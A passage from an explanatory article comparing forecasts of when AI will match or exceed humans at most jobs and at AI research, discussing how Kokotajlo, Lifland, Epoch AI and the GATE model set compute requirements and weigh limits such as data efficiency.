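| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | Judgement |
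| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | Judgement |

The dates span 22 years, but they don't all refer to the same event. An AI could replace one company's programmers long before it outperforms nearly every receptionist, judge and psychotherapist. But the different definitions can't explain the whole difference, because Kokotajlo also expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a few years of automating coding, and to improve quickly after that.

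Of these forecasts, only GATE still takes its compute requirement from the brain. In another model, Epoch AI keeps the rest of the compute-based method but sets the requirement by extrapolating a scaling law for language models, using what it calls "highly speculative guesses" for the inputs. The AI Futures forecasters say they now have better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

Human learning still affects their dates, though less formally. Kokotajlo found poor data efficiency and the inability to keep learning on the job especially plausible as limits that might stop current methods from reaching human level. He wasn't sure that automating AI research requires overcoming either, since a company could pool the experience of thousands of deployed copies. Lifland put his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, partly because the model doesn't account for a possible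 shortage of training data.
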